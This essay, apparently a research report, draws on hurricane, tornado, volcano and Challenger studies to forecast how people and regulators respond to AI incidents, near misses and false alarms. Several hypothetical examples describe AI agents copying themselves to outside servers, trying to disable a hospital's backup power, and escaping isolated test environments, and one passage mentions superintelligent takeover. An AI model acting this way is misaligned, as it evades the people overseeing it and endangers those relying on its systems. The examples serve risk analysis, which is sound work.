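Few people today have lived through an earlier AI warning. If AI incidents keep happening, more people will have, and forecasters will have to judge whether that experience makes them more likely to act. The averages from hurricane research are little help. Across 17 studies of real storms, Huang found a pooled correlation of .02 between past hurricane experience and leaving, with a confidence interval from −.06 to .09. At that correlation, if half of a coast's residents had been through a hurricane and half of all residents left, 51% of the experienced residents would leave, compared with 49% of the others.

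People can learn from a storm even if the average correlation between experience and evacuation is near zero, because "experience" covers very different outcomes. It includes a family whose house flooded, a family that stayed and had no damage, and a family that drove 200 miles inland needlessly. Suppose half of the experienced residents suffered damage and are 10 points more likely to leave than newcomers, while the other half escaped damage and are 10 points less likely. The average difference would be zero, although everyone had changed. Correlations across the studies range from −.12 to .30, which is wide enough to allow this. People's own accounts vary even more. Huang cites surveys in which fewer than 15% of households said past experience was a reason for leaving, and another in which 83% said they had relied on it.

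It makes more sense to separate hits (events that do serious damage where people live), near misses and false alarms. A false alarm is a warning that isn't followed by an event. A storm that turns away after officials have ordered an evacuation is both a near miss for the coast and a false alarm for the evacuees. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an AIHA article for workplace safety professionals, argues that most people don't see the difference between near misses and false alarms, and that the two look alike until something bad happens.

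### Two hurricanes in 13 days

Hurricane Helene passed Pinellas County, Florida, on 26 September 2024 and made landfall well to the north. Twelve people died in the county. Thirteen days later, Hurricane Milton made landfall to the south. *Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making in Pinellas County* (Dunn, Ibarcena Woll and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of residents that drew 1,324 responses between April and August 2025. Of those who answered for each storm, 67.5% had stayed home for Helene and 28.8% for Milton.

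Besides Helene, wider evacuation orders contributed to that 39-point fall. For Helene, the county ordered out only Zone A, the most exposed area, and people in mobile homes. For Milton, it added Zones B and C. But only about 18% of respondents lived in those two zones, so even if all of them had stayed for Helene and left for Milton, the wider orders would directly explain less than half of the fall.

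People who were under an order both times are better evidence. Discussing residents who stayed despite an order, Dunn and colleagues report that only 15.1% of those who stayed home for Helene did so again for Milton. They don't say whether this covers everyone who stayed or only those under an order, but the second reading fits their other figures better. If it covered all 842 people who stayed for Helene, about half or more of those who left for Helene would have had to stay for Milton, which is hard to believe. If it covers only those under an order, most people who disobeyed an order for Helene left for Milton less than two weeks later, and the wider orders can't explain that.

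The forecast for Milton was also more frightening. Before Milton, 78.6% of respondents expected the storm to be very or extremely serious for their community, compared with 33.7% before Helene. Many remembered warnings of a storm surge of 10 feet or more. But Helene had made such warnings easier to believe. "Helene flooded my car—I wasn't taking that chance again," one resident wrote. The forecast and the memory of Helene both encouraged people to leave, and nobody can say how much each contributed. After Helene struck, 11.5% of respondents had to leave wherever they had sheltered, so some residents may also have had no habitable home to stay in when Milton came.

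The sample is also skewed. Local emergency managers helped distribute the survey. About three-quarters of respondents were women, 92% were non-Hispanic white (compared with 71% of the county), and more than a quarter had household incomes above $150,000. The skew matters less for the change in evacuation rates between the storms than for the rate in either storm, since mostly the same people reported on both. It could still exaggerate the change if residents who regretted staying for Helene were especially likely to take part.

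On balance, Helene probably made people more willing to leave. Stanford News (2022) describes two other surveys that point the same way, one in Florida and Texas and one in California. In both, bad personal experiences were among the main things that led people to take or accept protective measures. One of those measures was a power cut planned by an electricity company to prevent a wildfire. That is close to a developer suspending an AI model, because customers lose a service they rely on in order to avoid a harm that may never come.

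Phone data seem to confirm the difference between the two storms. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Hurricane Evacuation Patterns Differ Based on Where the Storm Hits* reports that travel out of the affected region rose 29% in the days before Milton but only 5% before Helene. However, Milton mainly threatened coastal areas where hurricanes are common, while Helene did much of its damage inland. The comparison is largely between places, so it is weak evidence of what people learned from living through one storm. The researchers think inland residents were more likely to believe they were protected, and also had less money and poorer transport. Most of Helene's deaths were in counties with little history of hurricanes, including many that few people had left.

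Even in Pinellas, the lesson was narrow. Of those surveyed, 52.9% said they would leave only for a major hurricane, meaning Category 3 or above. The categories are based on wind speed, but much of the danger in the county came from water. Someone who follows this rule would stay for a storm like Sandy, which had winds of only 80 mph when it reached New Jersey. Among people who stayed for Milton, 43.8% said they were unlikely to leave for future storms.

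The experience of evacuating can also discourage people from doing it again. Some residents who evacuated for Helene complained that the authorities kept them off Treasure Island, one of the county's barrier islands, for days afterwards. Others left for one storm and stayed for the other, and felt they had "got it wrong both times".

### Near misses and how people read them

Researchers can't randomly assign people to real near misses, so psychologists have used hypothetical ones. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, ran two experiments. In the first, about 100 people imagined they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. According to ASIS's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), one group read nothing about past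 near misses, another read about one the previous year, and a third read about near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who read about near misses were less likely to buy insurance. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports the same result for specialists in risk and natural disasters.

Dillon and colleagues regard this as a mistake, in which people take good luck for evidence that they are safe. But some of the change could be reasonable. Consider a woman who has no idea whether a hurricane threat will end in damage to her house. Statisticians can represent her estimate with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), in which a and b work like running counts of harmful and harmless events. The estimated chance of harm is a / (a + b). She starts with Beta(1, 1), an even chance. Each harmless event adds 1 to b:

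- no events: 1/2 = 50%
- one harmless event: 1/3 ≈ 33%
- two harmless events: 1/4 = 25%
- three harmless events: 1/5 = 20%

She has made no error of logic. With so little to go on, three quiet seasons are real evidence.

The result depends heavily on what she knew beforehand and how she counts the three storms. If she had known that 50 of 100 similar storms did damage, she could start from Beta(50, 50), and three harmless storms would lower her estimate only to 50/103 (about 48.5%). If she thought each of the three storms had missed her house by pure luck, she might count each as half harmful and half harmless. That gives Beta(2.5, 2.5), which leaves her estimate at 50%.

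In the second experiment, Dillon and colleagues varied the stated probability of hurricane damage and asked participants to decide whether to evacuate. Near misses still had a strong effect on their decisions. This is harder to defend as sensible inference from past events, because people who have been told the odds have much less reason to estimate them from past luck.

Dillon's *Close encounters* suggests that near misses change how dangerous a hazard feels while barely changing how likely people think it is. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that a harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, and that this optimism helped explain why they took less protective action. Their willingness to take risks did not change. So the Beta calculation shows how far a careful person with little information could lower her estimate,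 but it probably doesn't describe how most people think.

A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, whereas people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. For example, if a tree falls in a storm and misses a house by a metre, the owner can conclude that the house came through the storm, or that a slightly different wind would have brought the tree down on it. The same pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. The participants ranged from novices to experts.

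All these experiments measured choices about imaginary events, and a real evacuation order might well swamp the memory of a near miss.

In 2019 Hurricane Dorian threatened Florida and then turned away. de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone areas by telephone as the storm approached, and 255 of them again several months later. Average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4. Concern about the consequences of a flood, its estimated probability and the damage residents expected had not changed significantly.

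That effect is small, and the near miss may not have caused all of it. People naturally worry more when a Category 5 hurricane is offshore than on an ordinary day months later, whether or not the storm hit. De Wolf and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone evacuated for the next hurricane. Still, if near misses made people as complacent as the experiments suggest, the effect would probably have been larger.

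A near miss can lower people's sense of risk while making them more willing to prepare. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* compared the views of people living close to a Colorado fire before and after it. Afterwards, they thought the risk was lower but were more inclined to take each of nine precautions, though these were only intentions. Perhaps they felt that the worst had passed for now but had also seen what a fire would do to an unprepared house.

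### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Officials often worry that people who evacuated unnecessarily will ignore the next warning, a drop in response that researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In the five studies of real storms that Huang found, a previous unnecessary evacuation had an average correlation of −.06 with leaving (confidence interval −.15 to .04). If half of residents had evacuated unnecessarily before and half of all residents left this time, a correlation of −.06 would mean that 47% of those who had evacuated unnecessarily would leave, compared with 53% of the others.

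The true effect could be larger, because people who left for an earlier storm tend to be more willing to leave in general. That would push the correlation up and hide some of their disillusion. Four of the five studies found negative correlations, but Huang considered six studies the minimum for a meaningful conclusion.

In July 1996, many people in South Carolina left for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later in the season. Dillon describes a 1998 study in which the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a cry-wolf effect between the two storms but found none. Having evacuated unnecessarily for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. It may have helped that residents could see on the news that the danger had been real and that Bertha had hit the neighbouring state.

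Tornadoes are a harder test because false alarms are common. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area while the warning is in force. Forecasters accept this rate partly because they would otherwise miss more tornadoes.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence of harm from false alarms. It compares deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different proportions of false alarms, adjusting for tornado strength and other influences. An increase of one standard deviation in that proportion (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average) was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

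Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, so they had to infer that people had ignored warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of each event what they had done. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Oddly, their estimates of how often false alarms happened were no higher than other people's. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who don't notice them. Something else about those counties may explain the result, or people may become less responsive without keeping count of false alarms.

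People would find it difficult to count false alarms. Trainor and colleagues point out that forecasters announce tornado warnings widely but have no system for telling the public afterwards that a warning was false, or why. Respondents also disagreed about what a false alarm is. Some included any storm that did not turn out as predicted, while others thought the term meant a siren that had gone off by accident.

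The largest of these surveys found no cry-wolf effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) questioned more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither the share of false alarms in a respondent's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether they had taken protective action. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who thought false alarms were frequent were, if anything, more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice both the warnings and the false alarms.

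That survey could have missed a modest effect. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, but many of those counties may have had only a handful of warnings. A measure that noisy tends to hide real differences. Simmons and Sutter, meanwhile, could not adjust for everything that makes one area deadlier than another. Most plausibly, a cry-wolf effect exists but is small, and a few extra people failing to shelter can still noticeably raise the number of deaths.

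False alarms may have only a small effect on how people respond to tornado warnings because sheltering takes just a few minutes in a basement or bathroom, so a one-in-four chance of a tornado is reason enough to go. People have far more to resent when protecting themselves means leaving home for months, as it did for the evacuees around Tungurahua.

### Predictions for AI incidents

The same AI incident will harm some people, narrowly miss others, and reach others only as distant news, so a forecaster has to specify whose response they are predicting. The predictions below are inferences from research on storms and fires.

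If an AI incident causes visible harm, more people will probably act on the next warning about a similar product. Suppose a scan-reading tool misses tumours in 40 patients, and two weeks later the regulator tells hospitals to suspend another tool with a similar fault. Hospitals that used the first tool would probably respond most, followed by others in the same country. Hospitals abroad would respond like the inland counties before Helene, and a bank that uses AI to detect fraud would probably see no connection. Users will probably also be more willing to accept a developer's decision to switch off a model as a precaution.

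The 39-point change in Pinellas probably overstates this effect, because memory of the earlier storm, the forecast and the wider evacuation orders all encouraged people to leave. The storms were also less than two weeks apart, so we can't infer from them how people would respond a year later. For an AI incident to have a similar effect, the harm must come from a distinct event that people can recognise as caused by AI, which excludes gradual change.

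The public will probably draw too narrow a lesson from earlier AI incidents. After a chatbot contributes to several deaths, people may decide to worry only about AI incidents that kill someone, much as many Pinellas residents decided to leave only for major hurricanes. They would then ignore an incident in which an AI agent copied itself to outside servers and hurt nobody, even though it might be more dangerous.

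**If an AI incident is contained,** people should on average become slightly less inclined to act on the next warning, unless they see the incident as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose an AI agent tries to disable a hospital's backup power, and an engineer who happens to be looking at the right screen stops it. The developer could truthfully report either that its safeguards stopped the agent or that an engineer caught it by luck. The first report should make hospitals less likely to act on the next warning, and the second should make them more likely to.

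Developers have reason to prefer the first account, and campaigners the second. Nobody knows which one the public would accept. Dillon notes that researchers have yet to study what happens when people who have interpreted near misses differently decide together. The reassuring account will sometimes be correct. If any one of several independent safeguards would have stopped the agent, the incident is evidence that the system works. An investigator can check this by counting how many things would have had to go differently for patients to die.

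The Colorado fire suggests that the period after a contained incident is a better time to ask hospitals to prepare than to ask them to stop using a tool. Hospitals may be less worried than before but more willing to arrange a substitute for the tool.

A run of contained incidents could do more damage. By the counting method, someone who has seen ten harmless AI incidents puts the chance that the next will cause harm at 1/12, or about 8%. If it does, their estimate rises to 2/13, or about 15%, still far below the 50% they started with. In practice, a shocking event would probably count for more than one harmless one, as Helene seems to have done.

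Counting past incidents also works less well for AI than for storms, because it relies on each event coming from the same process as the last. Next year's hurricanes will be much like this year's, but next year's AI models may be considerably more capable, so ten harmless incidents with older models are weak evidence about them. People who rely on the count will be too confident if the models grow more dangerous faster than the safeguards improve, and too worried if the safeguards improve faster.

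**If a warning about AI proves overblown,** the response rate to the next one should fall slightly. Huang's average for unnecessary evacuations corresponds to a fall of about 6 percentage points in the half-and-half example, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The fall should be closer to 15 points, or even larger, for a hospital that gave up a useful tool for three months, and close to zero for someone who avoided a chatbot over a weekend.

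A regulator can probably limit the fall by explaining afterwards what it knew when it issued the warning and why the harm did not occur. South Carolina's residents saw that explanation on television. After an AI warning, people will have no such explanation unless the regulator or the developer provides it, and they will apply their own ideas of what counts as a false alarm. A hospital may call a warning false because its own patients were not harmed, even though patients elsewhere were.

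Withholding a warning for fear of a false alarm can also reduce public trust. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others, which found that people trusted the National Weather Service less after false alarms and after tornadoes it had failed to warn them about. Lower trust made them less inclined to respond to future warnings. If a regulator doesn't warn the public about a dangerous model and the model then causes harm, it should expect fewer people to listen to its next warning.

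## Telling safe adjustment from growing used to harm

Hits, near misses and false alarms are separate events, but harm from AI could also grow through many small failures, none serious enough to force anyone to choose. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, one sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

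Kasirzadeh imagines how the world might look in 2040 on the second route. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Some of the harms reinforce themselves. For example, government surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance.

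This is a thought experiment, so it shows how harm could accumulate but not how likely that is. It assumes that society loses more in each disruption than it regains before the next. If people repair the damage and learn from it, the same incidents could leave them safer. In both cases people adapt, meaning they change their habits or expectations to live with a harm, whether or not this reduces the danger.

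### Living with Tungurahua

Tungurahua, in Ecuador, had been quiet for about 80 years before the 1999 eruption. The army enforced the evacuation of about 26,000 people from Baños and the surrounding farms. *Risk reduction through community-based monitoring* (Stone, Barclay and colleagues, 2014) describes how evacuees came to distrust official information. They turned instead to a group of neighbours who watched the volcano from a safe hilltop and called themselves Los Ojos del Volcán, the Eyes of the Volcano. On 6 January 2000, with the volcano active again, residents overran the army checkpoints and moved back into Baños. Others then returned to the farms.

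Since officials couldn't keep people away, they needed a way to get them out quickly. In late 2000 the civil defence agency and the volcano's scientists began recruiting volunteer observers, or vigías. The agency wanted to get warnings to the villages, and the scientists could see only two sides of the volcano from their observatory. Residents wanted to keep living there with less risk. The vigías, most of them farmers, looked after sirens and reported what they saw by handheld radio. They called in at eight every evening, even when the volcano was quiet. Organisers told anyone who missed several calls to take part properly or leave. By 2013 the network had grown from about ten people to about 35, of whom 25 were active.

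The largest eruption since 1918 came in August 2006. Vigías near the village of Juive Grande saw pyroclastic flows starting down the valley and helped get people out. The flows destroyed homes and land there but killed nobody. In Palitahua, on another side of the volcano, five people died. Most of the people who discussed those deaths with Stone and colleagues partly blamed poor communication, and there may have been no vigías in the village. The two places are hard to compare, though, because the local mayor had driven around the area begging people to leave, and the five had stayed anyway.

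Evacuations have become much shorter. Scientists had about 36 hours' notice from their instruments before an eruption on 1 February 2014. Two hours beforehand, they announced over the vigías' radio network that it was imminent, and most people in the threatened villages left without waiting for an order. Pyroclastic flows reached the valleys at the foot of the volcano about ten minutes after the main explosion, but nobody was hurt. Many farmers now have a second house in a safe town, where they sleep when the volcano is restless, and they go back in the morning to feed their animals. They lose far less this way than they did during the three months away in 1999. They also have more to return to, since land around Baños damaged by the volcano has become very productive, according to Primicias' *Juive Grande se levanta de las cenizas* (2024).

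People around Tungurahua seem to have become safer, even though scientists at the observatory think its eruptions have become more dangerous because they now produce pyroclastic flows. It is less clear how much the vigías contributed to this improvement. Stone and colleagues relied on 32 interviews, 19 of them with vigías, who have reason to think well of the network. The scientists' instruments also improved over the same years.

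The arrangement also has limits. The volcano has had larger eruptions than any since 1999, and some escape routes cross ravines that pyroclastic flows could block within minutes. People who feel safer may also take more risks. A senior scientist thought residents would live there anyway, but "might stay on a little bit longer than they should". Stone and colleagues add that a network like this would be hard to maintain near a volcano that seldom erupted.

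A hospital could adapt to a faulty AI tool in a similar way. Its staff would file an error report every week, even if they had found no errors, and would practise going back to human readers until they could do it within an hour. This would prepare them for the kinds of fault they had already seen, but not necessarily for the faults of a much more capable model.

### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

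The vigías' nightly calls kept people talking about the volcano. Without such a routine, people may stop mentioning a harm that still affects them. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues looked for this in 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted posts about the weather and compared the temperature with that week's 1981–1990 average.

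People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But once a county had been unusually cold at that time of year for more than five years in a row, people no longer posted more about the cold. They seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

Moore and colleagues then tested whether people who had stopped mentioning the cold still minded it. They scored the mood of posts that did not refer to the weather, and found that unusual cold made people gloomier even after five to ten years of it. Unusual heat in humid places had a similar effect, though those results are less precise. Scoring mood by the words in a post is crude, but the same body of posts showed that people's mood still worsened in the cold after they had begun to mention it less. The study covers only average temperatures, and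 people may find storms and floods harder to get used to. It also did not measure whether people who stopped commenting stopped acting.

People can miss a large change if their idea of what is normal keeps shifting. Suppose a harm grows by the same amount each year, and people always compare it with its level four years earlier. After 40 years, they will still notice only four years' growth, although the harm will have grown ten times that much. If the harm doubles every year instead, it will always be 16 times its level four years earlier, which is hard to miss. People are therefore probably more likely to overlook AI harms that grow slowly, such as a gradual loss of skill among doctors, than harms that multiply. However, people might update their idea of normal AI much faster than their idea of normal weather.

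Reporting gradual change as a series of yes-or-no facts can make it more noticeable. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake used for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

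The 387 people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 among the 379 who saw temperatures. This is a fairly modest gap of 0.40 standard deviations. In a test with 235 participants and data from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 for the lake graphs and 6.7 for the temperature graphs, a gap of 0.49 standard deviations.

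In a further experiment with 392 people, 73% of those who saw a lake graph thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. The trend was gradual in every graph. Liu and colleagues think people attribute a slow rise in temperature to ordinary variation between years, but see a run of winters without ice as a break with the past. People who saw a shift also rated the effect of climate change as greater.

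The lake graph therefore draws attention to a real trend partly by misrepresenting it, so Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of data where possible. They measured participants' views after one sitting of about two minutes, not participants' behavior, and don't know whether the effect wears off. If the effect carries over to AI, a health ministry would get more attention by reporting whether any hospital had turned patients away that month because of an AI fault than by reporting a slow rise in the average error rate. It should still publish the error rate as well.

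### Accepting a fault because nothing has gone wrong

Organisations can get used to a fault as well. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for the gas damaging the O-rings, but engineers found such damage after some early flights. Because the shuttle had come home safely, they analysed the damage, decided there was enough safety margin, and carried on flying. When they found more damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted.

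Vaughan thought the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules and were not reckless. Each decision seemed reasonable given the last one. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, but the company's managers reversed that advice after NASA questioned the evidence.

This resembles treating a near miss as proof of safety, except that the organisation's standard also changes. Engineers came to expect damage that had once violated the design rules. The idea is easier to apply after an accident than before one, because every complex machine has faults and most faults that engineers accept never kill anyone. A fairer test is whether the organisation found out why the fault had done no harm or just relied on the fact that it had done none.

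Suppose an AI developer requires that models never leave their isolated test environment. One gets out for a minute and does nothing harmful, so the developer decides that brief escapes are tolerable. A year later, another gets out for an hour, and staff compare it with the earlier escapes instead of the original rule. The new rule may be sound if they have established what kept the models from doing harm. But if they know only that no harm occurred, they are repeating the O-ring decisions. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's executives went ahead with tests despite warnings about poor monitoring. That decision alone doesn't show that the company had relaxed its standards, and investigators would need to compare it with how the company had handled earlier tests.

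### Monitoring AI incidents like a disease

Public health agencies often have to judge whether a disease is spreading from patchy reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose treating each type of AI incident in the same way and placing it in one of six phases:

- no evidence that it has occurred
- rare
- expanding rapidly and unmitigated
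- endemic and unmitigated
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated.

A type of incident is endemic and unmitigated when it has settled at a high rate relative to how much people use the technology, and efforts to control it have made no real difference. It becomes endemic and mitigated when it still happens but less often and less severely. These phases describe only the harm, so the public could still be outraged by an endemic harm. But if people have stopped objecting to an endemic, unmitigated harm, they have probably grown used to it.

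Abraham and colleagues tested whether public incident databases are good enough to identify the phase. They compared 75 self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database, which depends on news reports, with California's official records. The state requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The monthly figures from the two sources had a correlation of only .12, and their phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. News reports were therefore almost useless for tracking how the danger changed.

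Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall. That fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27) and could easily be chance.

There are no official records for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. They estimated use from the number of people who had starred, or bookmarked, eight popular tools on the software site GitHub. After adjusting for estimated use and media attention, they found that incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months.

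They classify deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated, which is partly a judgement. Their rules for the six phases produced "endemic and mitigated", but they chose the more pessimistic label because nobody had shown that any measure lastingly reduced the risk. Bookmarks also measure interest in a tool more than use of it, so the harm per deepfake could have risen or fallen.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. This seems better than a formula fed with news reports. But experts can also get used to a harm, as NASA's engineers did. They would be less likely to if they published their definition of each phase in advance and kept applying the same definitions to old and new incidents.

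The two cases also suggest that people are most likely to get used to a harm when no one can withdraw its source, because everyone else then has to adapt to it somehow. After one of its self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its self-driving operations, which it could do because it ran an identifiable fleet. People had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority tried to control them, and nobody can recall the copies.

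### Signs that separate the two

A fall in public concern measured by opinion polls, or in the number of incident reports, could mean that people are safer or that they have stopped paying attention.

Harm per use is more informative than total harm. If an AI tool misses fewer tumours per million scans each year, hospitals are probably adapting safely. The total number of missed tumours may still rise because hospitals use the tool more. Whether that matters depends on how many tumours human readers would have missed in the same scans. If they would have missed more, wider use could save lives.

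Forecasters should also look for changes in thresholds, such as the number of failures a regulator allows before it suspends a tool. A higher threshold can be reasonable if safeguards have improved. Most people around Tungurahua no longer move away for months when the volcano becomes active, but they now have better warnings and somewhere to sleep. By contrast, the engineers who accepted damaged O-rings relied mainly on a record of safe landings. A regulator that raises a threshold should be able to name the safeguard that justifies it, and outsiders can't check that justification if the regulator doesn't disclose the change.

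The number of reports can also fall even if the number of incidents doesn't. In July 2006, days before Tungurahua erupted, the provincial governor ordered scientists to stop reporting on the volcano because he thought they were scaring tourists away. He offered to answer questions himself, found that he couldn't, and withdrew the order within a day. An AI company worried about losing customers has a similar motive to report less. Detecting this underreporting requires a second source of information that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as compulsory records or random checks.

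In this invented example, hospitals in one country use an AI tool to read scans. Reports of missed tumours fall from 200 in the first year to 150 in the third, while the number of scans doubles, so reports per million scans fall from 200 to 75. Each year, the regulator also has specialists re-read 100,000 scans chosen at random. The table shows two possible results for the third year.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 3, if hospitals have grown used to harm | Year 3, if they have adjusted safely |
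|---|---|---|---|
| Scans read by the tool | 1 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Missed tumours reported | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Missed tumours found in 100,000 re-read scans | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Estimated missed tumours in all scans | 500 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Share of missed tumours reported | 40% | 15% | 37.5% |

Anyone who saw only the reports and the number of scans would think the tool had become much safer in both cases. In the first case, the tool is as likely to miss a tumour as before and twice as many patients are affected, but hospitals report a much smaller share of its errors. The regulator might then discover that hospitals had quietly begun to report only errors that delayed treatment by more than a month. Specialists found 50 missed tumours in the re-read scans. They would have found about 19 if the true rate had fallen as far as the reports suggest, and chance is unlikely to explain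 the difference.

The time it takes to stop using a tool is also worth tracking, because it can improve even when the error rate doesn't. If hospitals need two days to go back to human readers in their first drill and two hours in their third, a serious fault will harm fewer patients. If they have stopped holding drills because they can no longer manage without the tool, their patients are in more danger than before, even if there hasn't been a serious incident.

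## Predicting whether officials will give the order

People are more likely to leave before a hurricane if officials order them to than if officials only advise it. Anyone predicting how the public will respond to an AI incident therefore also has to predict whether officials will give an order. Officials may act too late if they wait for certainty, but orders given early will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

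### The cost-loss rule

Let p be the chance of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of an order, and e the share of the loss that the order would avert. Without an order, the expected loss is pL. With one, society pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. The order is worth giving if C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

p × e × L > C

An official should therefore give the order once p rises above the threshold p* = C/(eL).

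The volcanologist Warner Marzocchi and the catastrophe analyst Gordon Woo applied this reasoning to eruptions. In *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (2007), they noted that a few people usually decide subjectively whether to order an evacuation, with few numbers to help them. In *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* (2008), Woo set out criteria based on the share of evacuees whose lives the order would save.

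*Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) calculates how likely an eruption of Vesuvius, near Naples, must be for evacuation to be worth its cost. The paper puts the cost of a three-month evacuation at €8,000 per person. It bases the value of a life on an Italian scheme that offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 per person, to move away from the volcano. A long-term resident has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implies that the state would pay about €860,000 to save a life. The paper rounds this down to €800,000, which makes the cost of evacuating someone 1% of the value of a life. If evacuation would save the lives of one in ten residents in an eruption, the threshold is 1% divided by 0.1, or a 10% probability of eruption.

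Scientists may be reluctant to call for an evacuation at a 10% chance of an eruption because they don't want to cause a false alarm. Marzocchi and Woo point out that residents might find even a 5% chance intolerable.

The threshold depends heavily on e. Campi Flegrei, also near Naples, could erupt from many different places, so Marzocchi and Woo calculate a separate threshold for each square kilometre. They assume that a flow reaching a square would kill everyone still there, which makes e about 1 and the threshold 1%. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* uses a similar figure, 0.8%, for the volcanic field under Auckland, New Zealand.

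Marzocchi and Woo add that the threshold rises if many people refuse to leave, because the order then saves fewer lives. This holds when the costs are fixed, such as hiring buses. But people who stay home also keep earning, so much of the cost falls along with the benefit, and the threshold may hardly change.

Officials can also wait for the next scientific bulletin. In the Vesuvius example, with the threat equally likely to rise or fall, waiting is a mistake if it would leave more than an extra 10% of people in the area when the volcano erupts. This calculation makes waiting look worse than it is because it treats a rising threat as certain to end in an eruption.

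In an invented AI example, suspending a model would cost $100 million. The feared disaster would cost $10 billion, and a suspension would avert half of that. The threshold is $100 million / (0.5 × $10 billion), or 2%.

Suppose a regulator faces 100 such incidents, each with a 2% chance of disaster, and suspends the model every time, at a total cost of $10 billion. Without the suspensions, about two of the incidents would have led to disasters, costing $20 billion in total. The suspensions avert half of that loss, so the regulator breaks even. If the chance of disaster were slightly higher, every suspension would be justified, but about 98 of the 100 would still look needless afterwards.

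The record could look even worse for AI suspensions. A volcano erupts whether or not people have left, so everyone can see that the evacuation was right. But a suspension may prevent the disaster altogether, and then the public never sees that it was needed. If the regulator averted half the loss by preventing one of the two disasters, 99 suspensions would look needless.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to produce unusual numbers of earthquakes in July 1975. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reports that the French president visited in May 1976 and asked for a "zero risk" policy. After the first steam explosion, on 8 July, 25,000 people fled without an order.

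On 10 August the scientist John Tomblin put the chance that magma was present at 25% and, if it was, the chance of a large eruption at 50%, which implies an overall chance of 12.5%. Within days, other scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign of new magma near the surface. On 15 August Tomblin and two colleagues warned of an "irreversible process", and the prefect, France's senior official on the island, ordered the evacuation of 73,600 people. About 2,000 refused to go. The next day, according to Hincks and colleagues' timeline, the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

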